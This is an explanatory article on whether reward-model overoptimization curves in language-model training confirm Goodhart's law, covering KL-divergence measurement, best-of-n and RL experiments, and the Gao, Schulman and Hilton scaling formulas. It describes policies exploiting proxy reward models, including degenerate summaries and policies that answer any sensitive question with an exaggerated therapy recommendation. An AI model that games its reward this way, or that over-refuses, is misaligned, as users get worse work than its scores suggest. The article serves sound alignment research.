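# Do reward-model overoptimization curves confirm Goodhart's law?

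## Goodhart's law, its four variants and how reward models are tested

Writers on AI safety often say that overoptimization curves prove Goodhart's law, a saying from monetary economics now best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To produce the curves, researchers train a language model to score well on an automatic grader, continue training longer than usual, and plot the grader's score beside a second score that is treated as the true one. The grader's score keeps climbing while the second often levels off or falls, which looks like what the law describes.

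Published versions of the claim vary in strength. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) presented the best-known curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and described the loss of true performance as "in accordance with Goodhart's law". OpenAI, where all three worked, wrote in a post that the true objective starts to decrease "due to Goodhart's law". The second wording is stronger because it treats a saying as the cause of the decline, rather than as a description that matches it.

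Whether either phrase is right depends on what the law means. It could mean that whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure will tend to be somewhat worse than its score suggests, which follows from elementary statistics and doesn't need confirming with language models. It could also be the stronger claim that optimizing any imperfect measure hard enough will eventually damage what it was meant to measure. Counterexamples to that claim are easy to construct, and a falling curve from one laboratory shows only that the damage can happen.

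### The two wordings

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for quantities that had kept a stable relationship with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the bank had made the quantity a target. Some weakening of old relationships was to be expected in those years, which saw an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharply varying interest rates. But the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst in the quantities the banks had chosen.

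At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He later described this as a humorous, throwaway line. The best printed source is Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the conference paper.

The wording about measures and targets is two decades younger and has nothing to do with money. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, opened a book chapter with the law in the form "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then cited Hoskin and gave the sentence its familiar shape in a paper on audit in British universities, Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*. Her illustration was the upper-second-class degree: the more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps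 to tell one student from another. (Gao and colleagues credit the modern formulation to Hoskin, Thomas and Uminsky to Strathern. Both credits are fair.)

Neither wording describes a curve. Goodhart's gives no unit for "pressure" and no probability for "tend to", and Strathern's doesn't specify how much targeting turns a good measure into a bad one. Neither gives a mechanism. Two people could accept the adage and still disagree about whether a heavily trained language model will be slightly worse than its score suggests or worse than it was before the training.

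### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's law doesn't specify a mechanism, so people usually supplement it with a taxonomy of the ways a proxy can fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, a "regulator" cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so the regulator keeps the states of the world in which M exceeds a threshold c and discards the rest. A higher c represents stronger optimization. They distinguish four ways the relationship can fail, but concede in a footnote that these categories do not match what Goodhart and his contemporaries originally discussed.

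Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Selecting for high M then selects partly for high G and partly for high noise. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but the tallest recruits will on average play less well than a naive coach would predict from their height. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate two units above average on the proxy is, on average, one unit above average on the goal, and a candidate four units above average on the proxy is two units above on the goal. A higher proxy score still predicts a better candidate, but the expected gain in the goal is only half the gain in the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Demski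 and Garrabrant point out that a coach who knows how noisy height is can in principle avoid disappointment by moving the forecasts closer to the average, though this will not in general find better players.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases in which the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, so extrapolating from ordinary tall basketball players would have greatly overestimated his ability. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may be an oversimplified model that fits well only in the range where the data were collected, as a straight line can fit the early part of a bend. Or the world itself may change at some boundary, so that even a correct model of the familiar region fails beyond it. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal Goodhart especially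 worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal without causing it, and someone intervenes to raise the proxy directly. For example, people carry umbrellas on rainy days, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain. Selection alone does no harm here, because a farmer who picks out the days on which many people carry umbrellas will have picked wet ones. Manheim and Garrabrant add that an intervention can also weaken a relationship that the person intervening had understood correctly. For example, a builder might use a good model of local wind speeds to site so many windmills that they slow the wind.

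In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims manipulates the proxy. The usual example, possibly a legend, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras for the reward and left more snakes than before. This variant differs from the causal one in who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher's altering of test scores as causal if the teacher is also the person trying to improve learning, and as adversarial if the teacher is answering to someone else's target.

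Of the four variants, the regressional one fits Goodhart's law least well. A noisy proxy was imperfect before anyone optimized it, and in the simple normal case it is no worse at the top of the range than in the middle. Optimization has not made the measure collapse, so this variant could reasonably be left out of Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people most often interpret Goodhart's remark as the adversarial variant, which fits its subject of governments and markets. They also suggest that the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization increases, but they offer this as a rough generalization, without measurements.

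### Reward models

The "measure" in the language-model experiments is a reward model. Developers would like to optimize for qualities such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, but these require human judgment, which is slow and expensive. So they collect preference comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, and train the reward model to predict these choices. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the reward, for any response to any prompt.

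Reward models are usually built so that the difference between two responses' rewards determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one to the other. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent for the response with a one-point higher reward, and about 88 per cent with a two-point difference. Adding ten points to every reward would leave these predictions unchanged, so rewards have no natural zero, and scores from different reward models can't be meaningfully compared until they are put on a common scale. Gao and colleagues did this by shifting each reward model's scores so that responses from the starting model, before optimization, averaged zero, and by rescaling them.

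The language model being optimized is called the policy, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reward model it trains against is the proxy. Checking whether the training helped requires another score to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. This score could come from new human judgements, but Gao and colleagues used a second, larger reward model instead to save money. Human judgement can itself miss what people care about, a problem the OpenAI post mentions but does not address.

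Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two common ways to push a policy towards high proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to the prompt, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the top one, without changing the policy's weights. With n = 1 there is no selection, and selection gets stronger as n grows. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. After many small steps, the policy may produce text that the original model would practically never have written.

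### Measuring the distance travelled

To draw a curve, researchers need a horizontal axis, some number for how much optimization has taken place. They generally use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized policy and the initial one. For a given response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the old. The average of that quantity over the responses of the new policy is the KL divergence:

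KL = average of log [ π(response) / π_init(response) ]

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the new policy produces only a subset of the old responses, with their relative odds unchanged, the KL is minus the log of the probability that the old policy gave to that subset. For a subset that had a probability of 1%, the KL is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats.

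Best-of-n sampling resembles keeping the top 1/n of responses, which suggests a KL of about log n. The exact value is slightly less, and the derivation is short. Rank every response the initial policy might give by its proxy score, and let u be its position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best (assuming no ties). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lands at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of new probability to old. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u, and since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, the result is

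KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, about 10 nats. Taking sixty times as many samples therefore adds only roughly four nats, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion samples per prompt. This is why researchers use reinforcement learning to move further from the original model. According to the OpenAI post, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

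Gao and colleagues use the square root of KL divergence, which they call d, because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. The two examples have d values of about 2.4 and 3.2.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n has no term for the quality of the proxy, so selecting with an excellent reward model produces the same KL as selecting with one that assigns arbitrary numbers to responses. KL measures how far the policy has moved, and some of that movement may be unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. KL does give clean curves within one method.

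### Gap, flattening and decline

The claim that the proxy and the gold reward diverge can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the optimized policy scores higher on the proxy than on the gold reward, which leaves a proxy–gold gap. A stronger claim is that the gold reward flattens, rising less with each additional unit of proxy reward. The strongest is that the gold reward declines while the proxy keeps rising. The invented figures below show the difference.

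| Proxy reward | Gold reward: gap only | Gold reward: flattening | Gold reward: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

All three gold columns show a gap at the bottom row, but the practical advice differs. If there is only a gap, the developer should keep optimizing but distrust the proxy score. If the gold score flattens, further training eventually wastes money. If it declines, there is a best place to stop, and a developer who watches only the proxy will train past it. By the last row of that column, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

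If the gold reward declines while the proxy keeps rising, and both scores start on a common scale, the weaker effects also occur, namely a proxy–gold gap and a flattening gold curve. Either of these can occur without a decline, which the term "overoptimization" tends to obscure. Gao and colleagues introduce it as optimizing so much that it hinders the true objective, which requires a decline. But when they compare policies of different sizes, they also use the proxy–gold gap to gauge how much overoptimization has occurred, and that gap can widen while the gold reward is still rising. The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead. In their experiments, the proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of KL, so a gold curve that flattens when plotted against KL may not flatten when plotted against the proxy.

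Goodhart's own wording best fits a curve that flattens. If the regularity linking a proxy to a goal collapses, further changes in the proxy no longer predict changes in the goal, which stays roughly where it was. For the goal to fall as the proxy rises, the two would still have to be related, but in the opposite direction. One can stretch "collapse" to cover that reversal, but Goodhart did not predict it.

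The Hoskin and Strathern wording is looser. "Ceases to be a good measure" might mean that nobody can take the measure's readings at face value any more, in which case a gap is enough. Strathern's degree example suggests something nearer flattening, since the grade stops distinguishing between students. Her sentence is only about the measure, so it would be equally true whether students were learning more than before or less.

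Manheim and Garrabrant come closer to predicting a decline, because they open by describing optimization pushed until more of it is "ineffective or harmful". Their variants differ on whether the goal declines. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise yields a gap between proxy and goal but no decline, as the basketball arithmetic showed. Causal Goodhart can leave the goal flat while the proxy rises, though they allow that extreme interventions may do harm. The extremal and adversarial variants are compatible with a decline, as in the cobra story, but neither definition guarantees one.

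El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. On an overoptimization curve, the weak law would appear as complete flattening and the strong law as a decline. The paper proves that which law applies depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. Heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, favours the harmful outcome. A curve can therefore test this version of the law only if we also know how the proxy's errors are distributed.

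## Early measurements before the gold-reward setup, 2020–2022

In early measurements published between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether a language model's true score falls at all when its policy is optimized hard against a reward model. They did not examine how the proxy's errors are distributed. The three published results give partial answers, and only the earliest, which relied on human raters, shows a clear decline.

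### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The team trained reward models on hired labellers' choices between summaries of the same post. They then applied reinforcement learning to a policy that had already learned to imitate summaries written by the posters themselves. To control how far the policy moved, they subtracted a penalty from its reward:

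total reward = reward-model score − β · log [ π(summary) / π_init(summary) ]

The log term averages out to the KL divergence, so β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the initial policy. With β at 0.10, one of their policies ended 3.8 nats from its starting point. The distance was 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. Each value of β needs its own training run, so the points on a curve through the results are finished policies, not successive stages of one run.

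The team trained policies against one of their earlier reward models at a range of β values to find out how much a policy can be optimized against a reward model before its scores become unreliable. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. A policy's actual preference rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and its predicted rate is calculated from the reward model's scores.

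In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020), light optimization raised the rate at which people preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries. With more optimization, the actual rate fell away from the rate the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences". The paper plots both rates but doesn't list the values, and its text doesn't give the KL divergence at which quality peaked. Its sample summaries from an overoptimized policy were generated at a KL divergence of 250 nats from the original policy. Spread over fewer than 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was well over a hundred times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby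 citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Other summaries had much the same wording and ended with "pls halp", though they still conveyed the gist of the posts.

Most of the damage to summary quality probably came well beyond 20 nats. The team's final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and labellers preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the team trained these policies against later reward models.

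This experiment supports the strongest of the three claims, a decline, using human judgments as the ground truth. The raters judged which summary was better, as had the people whose choices trained the reward model, so a change of criterion is unlikely to explain the decline. But this is one result on one task, with a reward model that the team had since replaced.

A second test in the same paper suggests that the decline depends on the quality of the proxy. The team used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048 (about 6.6 nats), to optimize summaries against three reward models and against ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models.

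Stiennon and colleagues also published data relevant to Goodhart's original wording, about a regularity that collapses under pressure. They measured how often various judges agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same policy was better. The table compares a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained only by imitation with one of the same size after reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Agreement with labellers, imitation only | Agreement with labellers, after reinforcement learning |
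|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The larger reward model predicted human preferences less accurately after the optimization, as Goodhart's law would suggest. But ROUGE's agreement with human preferences also fell to chance, although this policy had not been optimized for ROUGE, and the labellers agreed less with one another (with a standard error of about six points on their agreement). The optimized summaries were probably closer to one another in quality and so harder to rank. If so, at least some of the reward model's decline would be unrelated to its use as a target.

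### Best-of-n and the WebGPT chart

Best-of-n sampling is cheaper to study than reinforcement learning, because one batch of responses can serve for every n at once. OpenAI explained the method in *Measuring Goodhart's law* (April 2022), the post that attributes the decline to the law. Draw N responses to a prompt, rank them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best), and obtain a true score for each. Then consider every possible group of n responses from the batch. The response at rank i wins its group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, so its share of all the wins is

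weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true scores with these weights estimates the true score that best-of-n would achieve.

Suppose four responses, ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, have true scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2. They form six pairs. The top-ranked response has the higher proxy score in three of them, the next in two and the one below that in one, so the estimate for n = 2 is (3×2 + 2×3 + 1×1)/6, or about 2.17. The same four scores give 1.5 for n = 1, 2.25 for n = 3 and 2 for n = 4. Four responses therefore give a whole curve, including a decline at the end, although the last point depends on a single response. Researchers would average over many prompts to reduce the noise.

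The post illustrates the method with a chart for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions using a web browser. *WebGPT* (2021) reports no decline under best-of-n sampling. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. The paper's best-of-n experiments used 4, 16 or 64 answers, and best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats. The post's only real-life example therefore comes from an experiment in which optimization helped, so it could show at most a gap between proxy and gold scores.

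OpenAI's researchers used two measures as ground truth for WebGPT: human preference and a "validation" reward model trained on a separate part of the comparison data. They used the validation model for most of their scaling experiments to save money. Its predictions matched human preference well for best-of-n, but the researchers endorsed it only for cases where no one had used reinforcement learning against a reward model.

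The post has no chart for stronger optimization, only its figure of around 10 nats before reinforcement learning starts to do harm. WebGPT can't confirm this figure, because the researchers deliberately stopped reinforcement learning at roughly 7 to 12 nats, depending on model size. Labellers still preferred the largest resulting model to its starting point 58% of the time. The summarization policies at 14 and 18 nats can't confirm it either, since they could have beaten the posters' summaries even after passing their best point. Ten nats is best treated as a rule of thumb for the reward models OpenAI had at the time.

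The post sets aside the failings of human judgement, but WebGPT shows why they matter. Its labellers judged answers partly by their references, and the paper warns that this rewards a model for choosing references that labellers will find convincing, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly. Labellers also had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. Measured human preference could therefore keep rising while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

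### A reward model held out of training

A held-out reward model, which had been a convenience for the WebGPT researchers, became the main instrument in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues split their preference comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized policies against the "train" model and used the "test" model only to score the results. This is the usual machine-learning check for overfitting, which tests a system on data it did not learn from. They ran the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

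In every case the two scores agreed closely at first and then diverged. In the main comparison, the divergence began after about 150,000 training samples (responses the policy had generated during reinforcement learning, not human comparisons). From then on, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. Bai and colleagues do not report that the test score fell during training, so the policy may have kept improving, but more slowly than the train score implied.

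They nevertheless call the policy "over-optimized" on the train model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization by a fall in the true reward. The 150,000-sample result doesn't show such a fall.

In these experiments, Bai and colleagues came closest to seeing a decline with small reward models. They trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, then scored it with the 52-billion-parameter reward model. Training against the smaller reward models eventually led to poor performance. However, almost all the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter language models, so small policies produced text unlike most of what any of the reward models had been trained on. Some of these runs also became unstable, and the team cut them short.

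Distance from the starting policy is harder to compare with the summarization work, because Bai and colleagues give no KL for the point where the scores diverged. They report that KL typically stayed below 100 nats and that, during much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. They explain that a small change to a policy alters its reward in proportion to the change, while KL, which starts at its minimum of zero, grows with the square of the change. They concluded that most of their training probably involved only such small changes. If so, their policies never moved as far from their starting point as the one that wrote "pls halp".

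A held-out model also reveals only the errors it does not share with the train model. Suppose the train model's half of the data happens to contain several long answers that labellers liked for other reasons, and the model learns to overrate length. The test model, which never saw those answers, will not make the same mistake, so the two models' scores will diverge. But if labellers overrated length throughout the data, both models will learn to overrate it, and their scores will rise together as the answers get longer but no better. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the experiments inconclusive because the two models might fail in correlated ways.

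Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, also compared snapshots of a later policy from different stages of its training. The reward model for this policy had learned from new comparisons collected as the project went on. The crowdworkers' choices, converted into Elo ratings as in chess, showed that the policy improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

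Part of that shortfall came from the test itself. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. This human check, too, found both a gap and an improvement. The summarization experiment also used human judges but found a decline, so the choice between human and model raters can't explain why the two results differ. The experiments also differ in the size of the reward model, how recent its data was, and how far training moved the policy from its starting point, and neither experiment isolates the effect of any of these.

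### What human raters add and what they cost

Human raters can disagree with a reward model for reasons that its training data never covered. Labellers can mark down a summarizer for ending its sentences with "pls halp" even if nobody anticipated that it would. A model judge has to extrapolate from comparisons between much more ordinary texts, and if it learned from the same comparisons as the proxy, it may extrapolate in the same direction. People also notice faults that no one has asked them to score. Earlier in the Anthropic project, the researchers saw that many policies had very high harmlessness scores but gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

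Human judgements are noisy, so measuring a curve takes many of them. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of training comparisons, and the researchers agreed among themselves about as often. If two neighbouring policies on a curve win 60% and 57% of their comparisons, it takes more than 2,100 judgements per policy for that difference to be twice its standard error. A ten-point curve for one reward model on one task would then need over 21,000 judgements, about a third of the 64,832 comparisons in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. Their training data alone had taken thousands of hours of labellers' time.

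Bai and colleagues called human tests slow and expensive, and the WebGPT researchers used them sparingly for similar reasons. Gao and colleagues wrote that overoptimization had been "frequently observed, but not carefully measured" because human preference data is expensive. They wanted to fit formulas to many curves, across reward models of many sizes, and would have needed even more labels because the differences between policies were small. They therefore used a reward model in place of human labellers.

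## The gold-reward-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The paper came out in October 2022, and a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. Gao and colleagues' gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They kept it fixed throughout.

### From gold labels to curves

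The starting policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, trained to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. A policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the team recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way, using 90,000 to train proxies and the rest to test how well a reward model could predict the labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with the largest half the size of the gold model. The team also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they did little better than guessing and did not fit the trend.

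These labels contain no noise. A response that scores slightly higher than its rival gets the same label as one that scores much higher, and the gold model's labels are always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random instead, but the results were noisier. Since all-or-nothing labels leave out the gold model's preference probabilities, the team afterwards rescaled the proxies' scores to fit them. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

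They then optimized policies against each proxy with best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for language models. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero. PPO still limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the initial policy. They left most PPO settings at their defaults and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

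An appendix shows best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy on one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
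| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, because enlarging a sample can't lower its highest score. The gold score rises, falls and rises again. The right answer is selected at n = 10 but has been replaced by n = 30, and the gold model eventually gives a pothole a higher score than a sponge. Gao and colleagues note that single questions don't follow a clean trend. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

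Prompts with short answers also cause a small problem for the horizontal axis. The KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, assumes no ties. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this expression as an upper bound on the KL, and the true value can be much lower. If the answer that the proxy scores highest has a 1% chance under the initial policy, the KL cannot exceed 4.6 nats, yet the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. The error should be small for prompts with long answers, since the policy rarely writes the same long text twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an alternative estimator.

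### Two formulas and their peaks

By trial and error, the team found a simple formula for gold reward under each method, with d as the square root of the KL:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, which starts at zero. The coefficients α and β are fitted and depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces that gain.

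The best-of-n curve is a parabola, R = αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/2β

Substituting this distance into the formula gives a maximum gold reward of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which it occurs.) A parabola is symmetric, so the gold reward returns to zero at twice the peak distance, which is four times the peak KL.

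For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point the bracket in the formula reduces to β, so the peak height is β times d. The gold reward returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL is about 7.4 times as large.

Both formulas peak and then decline for any positive β. If a run's measurements only level off, a fit will still yield a positive β and place the peak beyond the data, so a good fit alone does not show that a decline was observed.

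### A worked example

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for a best-of-n experiment. These values are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.178 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 1.217 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.162 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400. Researchers who stopped at n = 1,000 would see only a rise, with most of the gain coming before n = 100, and could reasonably report diminishing returns and no overoptimization. By n = 60,000 the gold reward has fallen slightly, to 1.16. The best of 60,000 responses is about as good as the best of 80, and still far better than a single draw. The gold reward would return to zero at d = 5, or roughly 200 billion samples per prompt.

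Reinforcement learning can go much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are also invented values, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL is about 20 nats and falls back to zero at about 148 nats. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises it to 3.09. Because the peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, a modest error in β can cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

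### The advance prediction

The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula, a parabola, is that Gao and colleagues chose it before seeing the data that tested it. At that point they had measured gold reward only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and compared the results with curves fitted to the earlier data alone. They call this "a true advance prediction" and conclude that their formulas predict accurately.

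How impressive this is depends on the unit, because the number of samples grows sixtyfold while d rises only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. A curve that has already bent noticeably by d = 2.43 has little room to vary over so short a stretch. The test can still distinguish a decline from a plateau. In the worked example, a formula that levelled off permanently at about 1.25 would fit the data almost equally well up to n = 1,000 but miss the value at n = 60,000 by 0.09. The paper shows the comparison in a chart but doesn't quantify the errors.

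The reinforcement-learning formula passed a weaker test. Gao and colleagues explain in the ICML version that they chose it after looking at the whole dataset, then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part and checked how well it extrapolated to higher KL. This tests whether low-KL data can determine the coefficients, but it can't rule out that they chose the logarithm because it happened to suit these runs.

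### Which runs decline and which level off

In the paper's main chart, which plots a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of many sizes, the gold reward "initially increases and later decreases", according to the caption. Lambert, in the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, describes the best-of-n gold curves as flattening and then falling. The reinforcement-learning curves have the same shape but use roughly ten times as much KL, and they fall much more sharply for small proxies. With larger proxies, the decline starts later and is gentler.

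Within the measured range, gold reward declined most clearly when policies were trained by reinforcement learning against small proxies. With the 12-million-parameter proxy, for example, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of both sizes and then fell.

In best-of-n runs with the larger proxies, the gold reward comes closest to merely levelling off. These measurements ended at a d of about 3.16, so a run could show a decline only if its peak, α/2β, lay below that. The peak moves outwards as proxies get larger, which leaves less of the decline within the measured range. For a good enough proxy, the formula would predict a decline that the measurements didn't reach. The paper doesn't list the peak or the size of the drop for each run, and a shallow drop near the edge of a chart is hard to tell from a plateau. The claim that gold reward declines is therefore much safer for the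 small proxies than for the 3-billion-parameter one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran into this limit when they repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they reproduced the main trends, including the decline under PPO. Best-of-n required so much computing that they went only to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. Overoptimization was hard to observe in that range until they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. In the worked example, the drop between the peak and n = 12,500 is only 0.03, which would be easy to miss.

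The overall shape of the curves seems to hold in other settings. Coste and colleagues found a similar shape using different models and a different dataset, and Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that their results on the WebGPT task looked similar.

### Larger proxies, more data, larger policies

For best-of-n, α and β both change smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fits every proxy and only β changes. With both methods, β falls as the proxy grows. These trends allowed the team to predict the peak gold reward for proxies of different sizes.

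Because α is the same for proxies of every size, the formula gives them all the same gold reward, α, at a KL of 1 nat, where d is 1 and log d is zero. Up to that point a tiny proxy is as useful as a large one, and differences appear only with more optimization. A developer who compared two reward models after a brief training run might therefore see little reason to pay for the bigger one.

To study the effect of the amount of preference data, the team held the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of data size and proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them raised gold reward very little. Above that threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster with more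 data.

The team tested whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps, and found that repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the validation loss, a measure of error on held-out comparisons, from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

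Surprisingly, larger proxies didn't start performing better than near chance much sooner. The team caution that this may be an artefact of their setup, because it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. They also couldn't find a clean law linking α and β to the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later tried to fill. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data.

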